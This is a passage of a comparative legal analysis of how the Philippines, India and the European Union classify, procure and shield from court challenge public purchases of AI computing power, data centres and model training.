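Build-operate-transfer (BOT) contracts now fall under the Public-Private Partnership (PPP) Code, which the Congress of the Philippines passed as *Republic Act No. 11966* (2023) to replace the BOT Law. The Code covers contracts in which a private partner finances, designs, builds, operates or maintains infrastructure or development projects and services "typically provided by the public sector", with both sides sharing the risks. It omits the old law's list of eligible facilities, which included information technology networks and databases.

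Service contracts and management contracts fall outside the Code, but Congress defined neither term. A PPP partner may earn its whole return from regular payments by the agency, which the Code calls availability payments, so a firm that hosts an agency's computers for ten years at a monthly fee could have either a service contract or a PPP. The most sensible test is probably who paid for the facility and who bears the loss if it fails. If the government finances part of a PPP, the procurement rules apply to that part, so chips that an agency buys for a partner's building are still goods.

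A national project that costs 15 billion pesos or more needs approval from the board of the National Economic and Development Authority (NEDA), the state planning agency, which became a full department in 2025. The head of the implementing agency can normally approve a smaller project, but NEDA's Investment Coordination Committee must approve a project of any size if the national budget will fund its availability payments. An AI cluster for ministries would usually need such payments because, unlike a toll road, it has no public users to charge. The 15-billion-peso threshold therefore mainly determines whether the full board must also approve the project. If the approving body does not decide within 120 days of receiving complete papers, the project counts as approved.

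Congress also capped the partner's profits. The approving body sets a "reasonable rate of return", and the partner must pay anything above it to the National Treasury. If the approved rate is 12 percent a year on an investment of 10 billion pesos and the partner earns 15 percent, it owes the Treasury 300 million pesos a year. When the agency itself starts the tender, the government may reduce the partner's losses with guarantees, if the approving body agrees. A firm that submits an unsolicited proposal may not request a guaranteed return, guaranteed demand or a subsidy, so it bears the loss if cheaper chips appear and its customers leave, even though the state takes any profit above the cap. AI firms may find these terms unattractive, since the price of computing is hard to predict over a long contract.

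The agency and the PPP Center, the government office that supports and monitors these projects, must publish the tender documents and the signed contract on their websites. Other laws govern the disclosure of provisions that are proprietary or could threaten national security or public safety. In an AI contract, a supplier would probably claim this treatment for chip prices, model licence terms and site security, which are some of the terms outsiders would most want to check.

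The agency must also hire an independent consultant to advise both sides on design and construction and to monitor their performance. The two sides split the cost equally. The consultant is optional during operation, which suits a toll road because most of its technical risk comes during construction. In an AI data centre, the most important matters, such as how often the machines are available and when the partner replaces them, arise during operation, so an agency would benefit from keeping the consultant.

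### What section 23 protects

Section 23 of the Code applies the ban on injunctions to PPP projects. Only the Supreme Court may issue provisional orders against the agency, the PPP Center, their officials or anyone acting under the government's direction. Like Republic Act 8975, the section covers a project from bidding and site clearance through construction and operation to termination.

Section 23 of the Code protects city and provincial projects as well as the national government projects protected by the older act. It also expressly covers the handling of unsolicited proposals, so a firm whose proposal an agency rejects cannot ask a trial judge to keep the proposal pending while it sues.

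The Code also bars temporary environmental protection orders, which let a court quickly stop an activity that threatens the environment. Data centres can use a lot of electricity and water, but residents who feared for their wells could not get such an order from a trial court against a data centre under a BOT contract. They might get one if the agency bought the same data centre with public money, because section 87 of the procurement act names only restraining orders and injunctions. Congress had named environmental orders in the PPP Code seven months earlier, so a court could reasonably treat their omission from section 87 as deliberate.

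Section 23 keeps the older act's exception for urgent constitutional matters where someone would otherwise suffer grave injustice and irreparable injury. The applicant must post a bond, which goes to the government if the applicant turns out not to have been entitled to the order. Bidders will rarely meet this test. BCA, the contractor in the passport case, tried to present its contract claim as a constitutional one and failed. Families whom an agency was about to evict from the site without a hearing would have a stronger case, and so perhaps would patients whose medical records a partner was about to use as training data.

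A judge who issues an order that violates section 23 faces the same suspension as under Republic Act 8975, on top of any civil or criminal liability, and the order is void. As under that Act, trial courts may still annul an award after a full hearing.

PPP contracts must also provide for arbitration or another alternative to court. Section 23 binds courts and does not mention arbitrators, so a partner facing termination could ask a tribunal for interim protection. If the agency ignored the tribunal, the partner would probably need a court to enforce the order and would face the ban again.

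### One GPU cluster, four contracts

Suppose a national agency wants a cluster of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use to train most AI models. It expects to spend 600 million pesos on a building and 1.4 billion on servers. It could buy both, rent computing time, pay a firm to train the model it needs, or sign a build-operate-transfer (BOT) contract.

| Route | Category | Who approves | Court that could halt it provisionally |
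|---|---|---|---|
| Buy servers and a building | Goods and infrastructure if the agency holds two tenders; in one contract, whichever is the primary purpose | Head of the agency | Supreme Court |
| Rent computing time | Goods | Head of the agency | Supreme Court |
| Hire a firm to train a model | Consulting services | Head of the agency | Supreme Court |
| Sign a BOT contract | PPP project | Investment Coordination Committee if the national budget pays; otherwise the head of the agency | Supreme Court |

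After a full hearing, a regional trial court could still annul an award made by any of these routes. For the three routes that are ordinary purchases, the agency also needs advance authority from the Department of Budget and Management if the project lasts several years.

If an agency buys the data centre through separate tenders for the building and the servers, the building is infrastructure and the servers are goods. The agency must finish the detailed engineering before it invites bids for the building, unless one contractor both designs and builds it. The builder needs a Philippine contractor's licence, and foreign firms may bid only under a treaty or an international or executive agreement. Foreign suppliers may also bid for the servers if their country grants Filipino firms the same right or if no local supplier has the equipment. A domestic bidder normally wins if its price is no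 more than 25 percent above the lowest foreign bid, but the agency may waive this preference when local production is insufficient, as it surely is for advanced GPUs.

If the agency buys the building and the servers under one contract for computing power, the whole contract counts as goods. A supplier of goods may normally subcontract only 20 percent of a contract, compared with 50 percent for infrastructure. The building makes up 30 percent of the price, so a server company could not subcontract all of it. It would have to form a joint venture with a builder or ask the procurement policy board for an exception. The purpose test therefore affects which firms can offer a complete data centre.

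Research agencies may buy equipment from a capable supplier without a tender if they use it "actually, exclusively, and directly" for research and development. A science institute could buy a cluster for training AI models this way, but it would have trouble defending the purchase if the same machines later ran a public chatbot.

Rented computing time is a general support service, so it counts as goods. Agencies may buy online subscriptions directly when no local provider exists, up to 1 million pesos, or 5 million with the agency head's approval. However, Congress excluded "internet and cloud computing services" from the off-the-shelf software that qualifies, so renting GPU time requires a tender or another ground for direct purchase.

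Access to an AI model is harder to classify. A chatbot subscription for office staff looks like software, or like the "web-based services" that also qualify. If the agency's own programs send requests to a developer's servers and the agency pays by volume, the service looks more like cloud computing. The agency might instead use direct contracting, which the Act allows for proprietary goods that only one source can supply. This ground suits a model whose developer does not release the weights. But the agency normally may not specify a brand name, so it would need a reason to require that developer's model, such as compatibility with its existing systems.

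Custom training of an AI model fits the definition of consulting services, which are those that need technical and professional expertise beyond the government's own capacity. The contract's purpose determines its classification, so it does not become a goods contract even if most of the money goes on computing. The agency chooses the highest-rated bidder, either on quality alone or on a weighted mix of quality and price. Consulting firms must normally be at least 60 percent Filipino-owned, but the agency may hire a foreign firm if the agency's head finds that Filipino consultants lack the expertise.

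Two of the Government's rules would complicate a large training project. Amendments may not raise the price by more than 20 percent, and the cost of restarting a failed training run could easily exceed that limit. A consultant that also supplies equipment has a conflict of interest, so a developer that offered to train the model and sell the agency its servers would risk disqualification.

The agency could avoid the consulting rules by commissioning the model as a research product under the same provision that lets research agencies buy equipment directly. The agency would then own the intellectual property unless the two sides agreed otherwise in writing, and the supplier could not sell the product to anyone else. A small local firm might accept this, but a frontier developer adapting its main model almost certainly would not.

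**Build-operate-transfer.** At 2 billion pesos, the project is far below the 15-billion threshold, but the agency would probably pay for it from the national budget, so the Investment Coordination Committee would have to approve it. If an AI company proposed the project itself, the agency could take 90 days to evaluate the proposal and 150 days to negotiate. The committee would have 120 days to decide. Rivals would then have at least 90 days to submit competing offers, and the original company would have 30 days to match the best one. If rivals had only the minimum 90 days and every other step took its full time, the process would take about sixteen months, long enough for better chips to reach the market.

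The contract must provide for staff training, a warranty after the handover, and the transfer of the technology needed to run the project and, where applicable, of assets. A partner could well argue that its AI model is not technology needed to run a data centre, and so keep the model.

### Is frontier AI "typically provided by the public sector"?

All of this applies only if the PPP Code covers the cluster, which is doubtful for some uses. The BOT Law's list is gone, so an agency has to show that the public sector typically provides the project or service, and whether it can do so depends on how broadly it describes the project.

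A data centre for the government's own records should pass, because ministries have long kept records and run computers. A supercomputer for universities probably passes too, since governments commonly pay for such machines. A data centre for training frontier models probably does not, because private companies do nearly all of that training.

An agency could answer that Congress meant to carry the old law's projects over into the Code. Congress moved pending BOT proposals into the new system without excluding those for information technology. This is a good argument for data centres and networks, but the old list did not mention developing AI models. The Code also covers other arrangements that have elements of a PPP "or as may be approved" by the approving body. A literal reading would let that body admit any contract and make the public-sector test pointless, so a court would probably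 read the phrase more narrowly.

The Bureau of Immigration's 21-year BOT contract for foreign residents' identity cards is a working precedent for an IT project on BOT terms. The PPP Center describes the project in *Alien Certificate of Registration Identity (ACR-I) Card Project* and lists it as operational. It began as an unsolicited proposal from two companies, DataTrail and Digiline, at an estimated cost of 135.6 million pesos. The work includes financing and designing the system, creating the database, producing the cards, maintaining and upgrading the system and training staff, at the bureau's main office, eight international ports and twelve district offices.

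The immigration contract shows that a BOT project can consist almost entirely of software, data and equipment, and that the government has accepted a term much longer than the life of any computer. It helps little with the public-sector test, because registering foreigners is plainly a task of the state. An AI cluster that processed visa applications would closely resemble the card project, but one that trained a general-purpose model for sale would not.

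An agency that wants both a data centre and a frontier model would therefore be safer signing a BOT contract for the facility and a separate licence or training contract under the procurement act for the model. If it put everything into one BOT contract, a rival could claim that the Code, and so section 23's protection, did not apply to the project. Few trial judges would grant an injunction on that basis, because a judge who was wrong about coverage would face suspension. But the rival could still ask for a ruling after a full hearing, and by then the partner might have spent most of its money.

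Trial courts probably keep their ordinary powers over purely commercial AI joint ventures. The PPP Code does not apply to joint ventures that are purely commercial and provide no public infrastructure or development service. If a state corporation joined an AI company to build a data centre and sell computing time to businesses, the venture could fall outside the Code. The procurement act's ban would not cover it either, because it would not be a government purchase. A regional trial court could then halt the venture with an ordinary injunction, unless Republic Act 8975 protected the building work as national infrastructure.

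## India's data centres as infrastructure and computing time as a service

The Philippines now protects nearly everything its government buys from injunctions by trial courts, but India protects only infrastructure projects. India has two official lists of infrastructure. The finance ministry's list, which affects what owners pay in interest and tax, includes data centres. The other, a schedule to the Specific Relief Act, lists the projects that courts may not hold up and does not mention data centres. A court may therefore still treat a data centre as an ordinary commercial project, even if its owner borrowed on infrastructure terms.

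The Indian government mostly provides computing power to AI developers without owning the facilities. Under the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, private firms own the chips and the government pays part of the price of using them.

### The finance ministry's list

The Harmonized Master List of Infrastructure Sub-sectors gives lenders and government agencies a common definition of infrastructure. The Ministry of Finance's *Data Centres & Energy Storage Systems included in Harmonized Master List* (2022), a notification of 11 October 2022, added data centres to the list's "Communication" category, beside telecom networks and towers. A footnote limits the entry to data centres in a "dedicated/centralized building" with at least 5 megawatts (MW) of IT load, the power available to computing equipment. A server with eight Nvidia H100s, a common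 AI chip, draws about 10 kilowatts, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 4,000 such chips, and a ministry's own cluster of a few hundred would fall far short.

India's finance ministry reissued its Harmonized Master List of Infrastructure Sub-sectors on 19 September 2025. Large ships were the only addition, according to Verma (2025) in *MOF releases Revised Harmonized Master List of Infrastructure Sub-sectors*, and data centres stayed on the list. The new footnotes still define data centres and set a threshold for them, according to Taxscan's *Finance Ministry Notifies Harmonized Master List of Infrastructure Sub Sectors*.

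The main benefit of infrastructure status is cheaper borrowing. The Tribune's *Infra status to data centres with over 5MW capacity* reported in 2022 that the status would give data-centre companies easier access to institutional credit at lower rates and help them attract foreign investment. On a loan of 7 billion rupees, an interest rate one percentage point lower would save the borrower 70 million rupees a year.

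Tax treatment can also depend on the list. In June 2026 the Central Board of Direct Taxes (2026) used the September 2025 version to specify which businesses qualify for an income-tax exemption that benefits sovereign wealth funds and pension funds investing in infrastructure. A fund could qualify through the list by investing in a 6 MW data centre, but would need another ground for a 4 MW one. TaxHeal's *Exemption to a foreign company on any income arising in India* (2026) describes a separate exemption, proposed in the government's 2026 budget, for foreign companies that buy services from a "specified data centre" in India. That exemption does not rely on the master list.

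Officials use the finance ministry's procurement manuals, not the master list, to decide how to buy. The draft second edition of the ministry's *Manual for Procurement of Consultancy services* (2024) refers to separate manuals for goods, works, consultancy and non-consultancy services, the same four categories that the World Bank uses. A ministry that rents space in a 20 MW data centre is buying a service, although the data centre counts as infrastructure for the bank that financed it.

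### The ban on injunctions

The Specific Relief Act of 1963 governs when Indian civil courts may grant injunctions or order someone to perform a contract. Parliament amended it in 2018 to keep lawsuits from delaying infrastructure. Under section 20A, no court may grant an injunction in a suit under the Act "involving a contract relating to an infrastructure project specified in the Schedule" if the injunction would impede or delay the project. Section 41, which lists the situations in which courts must refuse injunctions, gained a similar but slightly wider clause, (ha), which also protects the continued provision of the facility and of the services that are the subject of the project.

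Section 20B requires state governments to designate special courts for suits about infrastructure contracts, in consultation with the chief justice of the state's High Court. Under section 20C, courts have twelve months from the service of the summons to decide a suit and may extend this by at most six months, so a plaintiff who cannot stop a project should still get a judgment fairly soon.

The Indian ban, unlike the Philippine ones, covers final as well as provisional injunctions and applies only to suits under the Specific Relief Act. On its wording, a court cannot grant an injunction even after a full trial if that would delay the project. A firm that loses a public tender usually files a writ petition instead, which High Courts hear under a separate constitutional power to review government decisions.

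### How the Delhi High Court has applied it

The ban can also apply to people who have no contract. In *Hari Ram Nagar & Ors vs Delhi Development Authority & Ors* (2019), four people who claimed land in the Delhi village of Khichripur asked the Delhi High Court to stop the Delhi Development Authority, a planning agency, from demolishing their houses the next day. When the judge, Rajiv Sahai Endlaw, asked what the land was for, the agency's lawyer, who lacked full instructions, said it was for extending a hospital. Because hospitals are on the Schedule, Endlaw treated the case as an infrastructure suit and refused to restrain the agency.

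Endlaw reasoned that section 20A covers a suit "involving" a contract, even if the two sides are not parties to that contract. Contractors build practically all infrastructure, so anyone who stalls a project interferes with somebody's contract. He said he was preferring the section's purpose to its literal meaning. The plaintiffs' lawyer then argued that the land was really for a road, but this did not help because the Schedule also lists roads.

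This was an early order by a single judge, who had only a lawyer's vague account of the project. He told the agency to send a senior officer who knew the purpose of the land. Still, if other courts follow him, the ban would cover neighbours and landowners as well as contractors. For a data centre on the Schedule, that would include residents who sue over noise or water use.

The case closest to data centres concerned mobile-phone equipment in a railway tunnel. Crest Digitel had won a tender in 2019 to provide coverage on Delhi's Airport Express Line. In February 2025 the metro company gave similar work to Indus Towers without a tender, at about half Crest's licence fee. Crest filed a writ petition, but Supreme Today's *No Injunctions for Infrastructure Projects* (2025) reports that Justice Sachin Datta declined to interfere. He noted that the Schedule lists telecommunication services, and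 he drew on sections 20A and 41(ha) although Crest had not sued under the Specific Relief Act.

The ban was only one of his reasons. Indus had agreed during the hearing to pay the same fee as Crest, which removed the main grievance, and the metro company had records of Crest's poor service and failure to introduce 5G. But the case shows that the Indian ban can protect equipment installed in an existing structure. In the Philippine passport case, only the civil works in a publicly funded IT project counted as infrastructure, but the Indian Schedule has no such limit for telecommunications.

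Contractors have had little success in stopping the government from dismissing them. The road builder Roadway Solutions has repeatedly fought the National Highways Authority of India. In a case filed in 2023, which LatestLaws summarises, the Delhi High Court refused to halt a new tender for a highway contract that the authority had terminated. The court explained that Parliament had wanted to encourage foreign investment and reassure investors after long delays in public-private partnerships.

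The Delhi High Court's *National Highways Authority of India v Roadway Solutions India Infra Limited* (2026) concerned a section of the Delhi–Mumbai expressway, where travellers were making a detour around 87 unfinished kilometres. At the contractor's request, a single judge had barred the authority, until the next hearing, from acting on its notice of intention to terminate the contract. On 13 January 2026 two judges lifted that restraint. They called section 41(ha) a "clear embargo" on the courts' power and held that an arbitrator could compensate the contractor if the authority was in the wrong.

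The judges barred the authority from cashing the contractor's bank guarantees or insurance bonds, or making a final order recovering its costs, until the single judge decided the pending application. The authority could still terminate the contract and hire someone else. A similar order would protect the guarantees of a firm that has financed a data centre, but would not stop it from losing the project.

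A later ruling, from the summer of 2026, applied the ban more flexibly. The same firm tried to stop the termination of another highway contract. The court held that the authority could end that contract only for specified defaults, after notice and a chance to fix them. Karbhari (2026), in *Analysis of Roadway Solutions India Infra vs NHAI*, regards this as a significant gain for contractors. Roadway still lost. According to Mondaq's *Roadway Solutions India Infra Limited vs National Highways Authority Of India*, the court weighed sections 20A and 41(ha) as part of the balance of convenience, which compares the harm each side would suffer. A contractor might therefore win in an exceptional case, which would be impossible under an absolute ban. This approach is easier to justify for applications before arbitration, because they arise under the Arbitration and Conciliation Act and are not suits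 under the Specific Relief Act.

### Whether a court could halt a data-centre contract

The Schedule that Parliament enacted in 2018 does not list data centres. Its communication category lists fixed telecommunication networks, telecommunication towers and telecommunication services. The central government may amend the Schedule by notification, but it must lay each notification before both Houses of Parliament for thirty days, and the Houses may jointly change or cancel it. The finance ministry's 2022 notification updated the master list but did not amend the Schedule.

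On a narrow reading of section 20A, a court may enjoin a data-centre contract under the ordinary rules. The section defines an infrastructure project by reference to the Schedule, and a ministry should not be able to widen a ban on injunctions by editing a list that it keeps for lenders. The master list also supports this reading, because in 2022 the ministry added data centres as a new item next to "Telecommunication & Telecom Services", which would have been unnecessary if telecom services already included them.

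The government, or a data-centre company that wanted to keep its contract, could argue for a wider reading. The Schedule's entry for telecommunication services is broad, and the ministry classes data centres under communication. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Specific Relief Act 1963 amendment* notes that the ministry's Department of Economic Affairs is responsible for both lists. If judges read the section by its purpose, as Endlaw did, they might see little reason to protect a telecom tower but not the building that stores the data it carries. Section 41(ha) would then also protect computing time sold from the building, as the service the project exists to provide.

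The narrow reading is probably correct for an AI data centre. Endlaw interpreted the words about who is suing broadly, but he still checked that the project itself was on the Schedule. A building full of chips that train models is harder to classify as a telecom service than the antennas in the metro tunnel, which carried phone calls. The wider reading would be more plausible for a facility that mainly houses a telecom operator's network equipment.

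Parts of a data centre may still be protected. Electricity generation and transmission are on the Schedule, so a court might be unable to stop work on a site's power line but could still stop work on the building. The Schedule also covers the capital assets of educational institutions, which might include a supercomputer that a university builds for its own teaching and research.

Even outside the ban, an injunction would be hard to get, because Indian judges are reluctant to stop public contracts of any kind. In the Supreme Court of India's *M/s. N.G. Projects Limited versus M/s. Vinod Kumar Jain & Ors* (2022), a bidder for a road contract in the state of Jharkhand had lost partly because its bank guarantee was not in the prescribed format. The High Court annulled the award. By then the winner had finished the earthwork on 21.9 of the road's 24 kilometres, and the Supreme Court restored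 the contract. It relied on older decisions under which judges review how officials chose a bidder, not whether they chose well. It also relied on advice that judges be especially hesitant about technical contracts, which applies at least as well to buying AI chips as to building a road.

The gap in the Schedule matters mainly when a plaintiff has a strong case, for instance if a ministry gave a data-centre contract to a favoured firm without a tender. A court could then weigh the merits without first explaining why section 20A did not stop it. The government could close the gap with a one-line notification.

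### How the IndiaAI Mission buys time on chips

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees. About 45.6 billion of that is for computing capacity, according to the Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026). The mission invites firms to bid an hourly price for each type of GPU and puts the successful bidders on an approved list, a process that Indian officials call empanelment. The lowest bid, known as L1, sets the rate. The firms buy, house and run the GPUs.

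Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that ten firms undertook to supply 18,693 GPUs, including 12,896 H100s, in the first round of bidding, and that four more joined in the second. The firms include Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta. After three rounds, the average L1 (lowest-bid) rate was nearly 115 rupees per GPU hour, and an H100 cost around 140 rupees per hour.

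Users pay less than that. Akshita Singh, in *India's AI compute race*, puts the price at around 65 rupees per GPU hour, well below international rates. If a start-up runs 100 GPUs day and night for thirty days, it uses 72,000 GPU hours. At the average rate, the provider earns about 8.3 million rupees, of which the start-up pays 4.7 million and the state 3.6 million.

Start-ups, small businesses, researchers, universities and government agencies apply through an online portal, and larger requests receive extra review. AI developers therefore compete mainly for allocations rather than contracts. Singh reports disagreement about how to allocate the capacity. Omprakash Subbarao, of a research body at the Indian Institute of Science, worried that first come, first served would favour institutions that are good at writing proposals, and suggested starting researchers with small allocations that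 are easy to get. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY would give most of the capacity to a few strong players, because scale matters so much in training frontier models.

The supply grew from more than 38,000 GPUs in March 2026, by the ministry's count, to more than 45,000 by June, according to the Financial Express. By the March count, the mission had approved 190 projects. Of these, 78 belonged to government bodies, 76 to start-ups and small businesses, and the rest to researchers and students, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). By August there were 237 projects, with 9.3 million GPU hours between them, according to the news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

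Those hours are few for so many chips, since 45,000 GPUs running around the clock would use up 9.3 million hours in about nine days. The figure may leave out the 20 teams that get separate support from the mission for their foundation models (large, general-purpose models), so actual use is probably higher. But a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now".

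### What category the purchase belongs to

Rented GPU time fits best in the category of non-consulting services, as it does under the World Bank's categories. The state selects providers on price and does not ask them for advice. It is not buying goods, because the chips never become public property, and it is not commissioning a building.

The first rounds may not have been purchases in the usual sense, though. The Indian Express' *India's GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end* (2026) reports that the government does not pay for the GPUs and only offers users a discount. A start-up that rents the chips is the customer, and the state's share resembles a grant, while a ministry that rents them for its own work is procuring a service. Both use the same approved list, and the tender that created it fixed the price for both.

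In the latest round, the mission wants 10,000 more GPUs. An official told Business Standard that the government will buy five years' worth of GPU time from the winners, then hand it out to applicants. This makes the state the customer, whoever uses the chips, and moves the risk of idle machines from the firms to the public. Under the earlier terms, a provider earned nothing from the mission for a GPU that nobody rented, much as a toll-road concession holder earns nothing from an empty road.

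If the commitment covered ten thousand GPUs running continuously for five years, it would come to 438 million hours. At 115 rupees an hour, that would cost about 50 billion rupees, more than the mission's whole budget for computing. The ministry would need lower rates, fewer hours or more money. The official's example rates ranged from 57 rupees an hour for an Intel Gaudi 2 to 168 for an AMD MI300X, so the cost depends heavily on which chips the winning bidders supply.

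The government also intends to let the providers sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates, which will be higher than the L1 rates. Some of the same machines could then serve both a subsidised Indian university and a foreign company paying full price. This resembles a public-private partnership because public demand supports a private facility with other customers, but the provider keeps the GPUs at the end of the five years instead of handing them over to the state. They will probably be worth little by then, so the state gives up less than it would by letting a private firm keep a bridge.

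### Machines the government owns

The state does buy computers when it needs control over them. In February 2026 the mission's chief executive told The Indian Express that some government AI work has to stay on government-owned hardware. The ministry had therefore issued a tender to add GPUs to Meghraj, the cloud service that the National Informatics Centre runs for public bodies. ANI's figures for August include an order for an AI system of 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 billion billion calculations per second. This is probably the high-performance AI system that the Financial Express reports the government plans to set up in Delhi.

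These machines provide little computing power compared with the rented supply. If the 1.1 exaflops refer to the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, about 1,100 H100s could deliver them, while the portal has more than 45,000 GPUs. A building that held only the 1.1-exaflop system would be too small for the master list.

India has long owned computers for science. Mehta (2026), in *India Expands Supercomputing to Boost AI, Weather, and Scientific Research*, reports that the National Supercomputing Mission has deployed 40 supercomputers. Gujarat's state government instead gives its departments, institutions and selected start-ups access to shared machines under the label "GPU-as-a-Service", according to IANS's *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects* (2026).

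If the state buys chips for Meghraj instead of computing time, the chips are goods and any building for them is works. The state has to replace the chips when they age and pay for them when they stand idle, but it doesn't depend on a provider that could raise its price, go bankrupt or give priority to a foreign customer. A firm that lost the Meghraj tender could ask a High Court to suspend the purchase. The judge would probably hesitate to do so, as in the Jharkhand road case, but section 20A would apply only if the government could show that the machines belonged to a project on the Schedule.

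## The European Union's supercomputers and AI gigafactories

The European Union obtains computing power in much the same two ways as India. It owns supercomputers, which it buys through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a body it runs with member states and industry. It also intends to buy computing time from the firms that build its planned "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI models. In EU law, whether a buyer purchases a machine or time on one has little effect on how it must run the tender, and almost none on a losing bidder's right to challenge the result.

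### Works, supplies and services

Public bodies in the 27 member states make most of their larger purchases under national laws that carry out the European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014). The directive divides contracts into three categories. Works contracts cover construction, with or without design. Supply contracts cover buying, leasing or renting products, and may include incidental installation. Service contracts cover everything else. Consulting has no category of its own, so the same rules apply when a ministry hires an adviser or a cloud host.

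The definition of works includes having a building realised "by whatever means" to requirements that the authority specifies, if the authority has a decisive influence on its type or design. If a landlord builds a data hall to a ministry's plans and then rents it to the ministry, the contract is probably for works, even though the ministry never owns the hall.

The category matters most for smaller projects, because the directive applies only above certain thresholds, which follow those in the WTO agreement. For central government, these thresholds are about €140,000 for supplies and services and about €5.4 million for works. A ministry that spends €4 million on converting a machine hall can therefore follow national rules alone, but if it spends €4 million on AI servers, it must hold a tender open to the whole EU.

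Supplies and services share a threshold and largely the same procedures, but the choice between them can still decide whether the directive applies, because the European Union values long contracts differently in each category. Officials value a long lease over its whole term, as under the WTO agreement. For a service contract that has no total price and runs for more than four years, they count only 48 months of payments. Suppose a central ministry pays €2,000 a month for ten years to use an AI server. If it leases the server, the contract is worth at least €240,000 and needs an EU-wide tender, but if it buys computing time on the provider's server, the contract is worth €96,000 and does not need one.

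When one contract combines categories, the rules for its main subject apply to all of it. Between supplies and services, the main subject is the one with the higher estimated value. The directive sets no such value test for contracts that include works, so a court has to decide what the contract is mainly for. In the earlier example of a data centre with a €30 million building, €60 million of servers and €10 million of operation, the servers are worth more than the operation, so the contract is for either supplies or works. Which one hardly matters, because €100 million is far above both thresholds.

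If a university hospital (a public buyer in most member states) spends €2.5 million on a building and €2 million on servers, the €4.5 million contract is below the threshold for works but well above the one for supplies. A buyer that wants to avoid a tender therefore has a reason to describe the project as a building. The directive forbids buyers to choose a valuation method in order to escape the rules, or to split a purchase with that effect unless they have objective reasons. Neither rule specifies how to determine the main purpose of a mixed project.

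### Software and AI models

Buyers label each tender with a code from the Common Procurement Vocabulary, the EU's standard list of things that public bodies buy. Codes beginning with 48 cover software packages and information systems, which are supplies, such as licences for an office suite. Codes beginning with 72 cover IT services, including software development, such as writing a program for one tax office. If the tax office pays €1 million for licences and €1.5 million to have the software adapted, the whole contract is for services.

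AI models are classified much as they are under the World Bank's categories. A copy of the model weights is close to packaged software and so counts as a supply, while custom training and access over the internet are services.

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) describes the finer division that the EU's cybersecurity agency uses for cloud services. Customers may rent raw processing and storage (infrastructure), tools for building and running their own programs (platform) or a finished program (application). Rented AI chips are infrastructure, and a chatbot for office staff is an application. A model that a ministry's programmers build into their own software comes closest to a platform. All three are services under the directive. If an official codes a chatbot subscription as packaged software, the mistake rarely has consequences.

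A contract to train a new model may fall outside the directive if the work counts as research and development. The directive covers research services only when the buyer alone benefits from the results, uses them in its own affairs and pays the full cost. A frontier developer would probably want to use what it learned in its other models. If the contract allows this, the ministry may be free to choose the developer without following the directive, though the EU's basic principles of equal treatment still apply.

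### When a data centre is a concession

*Directive 2014/23/EU* has separate rules for concessions. The state may pay part of the operator's reward, but the operator must take on an operating risk, which can be demand risk (too few customers come), supply risk (the operator cannot provide what it promised) or both. Under normal conditions, the operator must have no guarantee of recovering its investment and costs, and its possible loss must be more than nominal.

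Suppose a state gives a firm the right to build a data centre on public land and sell computing time to universities and companies, and the project costs the firm €100 million over the contract's term. If the state promises to buy all the unsold time at a price that covers the firm's costs, the firm bears no real risk and the contract is an ordinary public contract. If the state guarantees €40 million and the firm has to earn the rest from customers, the contract is a concession. If the state guarantees €99 million, the firm can lose only €1 million, which a court might well call nominal. Contracts for AI computing meet the requirement of real risk more easily than contracts for many public services, because nobody can predict the price of an hour of chip time ten years ahead.

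Whether a contract is a concession matters more than whether it is for supplies or services. The threshold for concessions, including service concessions, is about €5.4 million, and the buyer has much more freedom to design the procedure. A city could grant a €3 million concession to run a small computing centre without following either directive, but would need an EU-wide tender to buy €3 million of computing time.

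If the state combines the concession and a €5 million order of computing time for its ministries in one contract, and that order could stand alone, Directive 2014/24/EU governs the whole contract. The state can keep the lighter rules for the concession by awarding the order separately.

### Standstill, suspension and the public interest

Losing bidders rely on the European Union's *Council Directive 89/665/EEC* (1989) and a parallel directive for utilities, together known as the Remedies Directives. These directives require every member state to have a court or review board that can hear complaints about public contracts, suspend a purchase, annul unlawful decisions and award damages.

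After choosing a winner, the buyer must wait at least ten calendar days before signing, a standstill much like the World Bank's. The period starts the day after the buyer electronically sends the other bidders its decision and reasons, so a ministry that sends them on 1 June can sign on 12 June at the earliest. The utilities version, which Better Regulation's *Article 2a Standstill period* reproduces, applies to concessions as well as ordinary contracts. As at the Bank, orders under a framework agreement, for which a central body has already picked the suppliers, may be exempt. Many public bodies buy cloud services this way, so a rival may learn of a large order only after the buyer has placed it.

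If a losing bidder challenges the award, the buyer may not sign the contract until the review body has decided either the case itself or a request for interim measures. This suspension is automatic, so the bidder, unlike BCA in the Philippine passport case, does not have to prove urgency or irreparable harm. It covers only challenges to the award. If a chip maker complains during the tender that the specification fits only its competitor's product, the tender may continue unless the review body orders otherwise.

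A member state may let its review body weigh the public interest and refuse interim measures that would do more harm than good overall to those concerned, for instance because a hospital's hosting contract is about to run out. The bidder keeps its other rights and may still win damages.

If the Court of Justice follows the opinion of Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona in two Portuguese cases, member states may not make that decision for the judge in advance. Arthur Cox's *Public Procurement* reports that he considers a law incompatible with the directive if it obliges courts to lift the suspension provisionally once someone shows that EU funds help pay for the contract. His opinion does not bind the Court, but it matters for AI data centres, since many of them will have some EU money.

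If a buyer awards a contract directly, without the notice the law requires, the review body must normally declare the contract ineffective, even if it has been signed. For overriding reasons of general interest, the review body may instead keep the contract in force and fine the buyer or shorten the contract. A ministry that buys a frontier model from its developer without a tender, on the ground that nobody else can supply it, could lose the contract this way if a rival shows that a reasonable alternative existed.

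These rights are the same for works, supplies, services and concessions above the thresholds, so the category affects them only by determining which threshold applies. In the example above, a firm that lost the €4 million server order would have the standstill and the automatic suspension, while a firm that lost the €4 million conversion of the machine hall would have only the rights that national law provides.

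Unlike the Philippine and Indian bans on injunctions, EU law lets challengers go to a review body, which can weigh the harm from delay in each case. A year-long dispute over a large AI purchase could leave the buyer with last year's chips. But review also benefits the buyer, because it can correct an unlawful award before anyone has spent the money.

### How EuroHPC bought JUPITER

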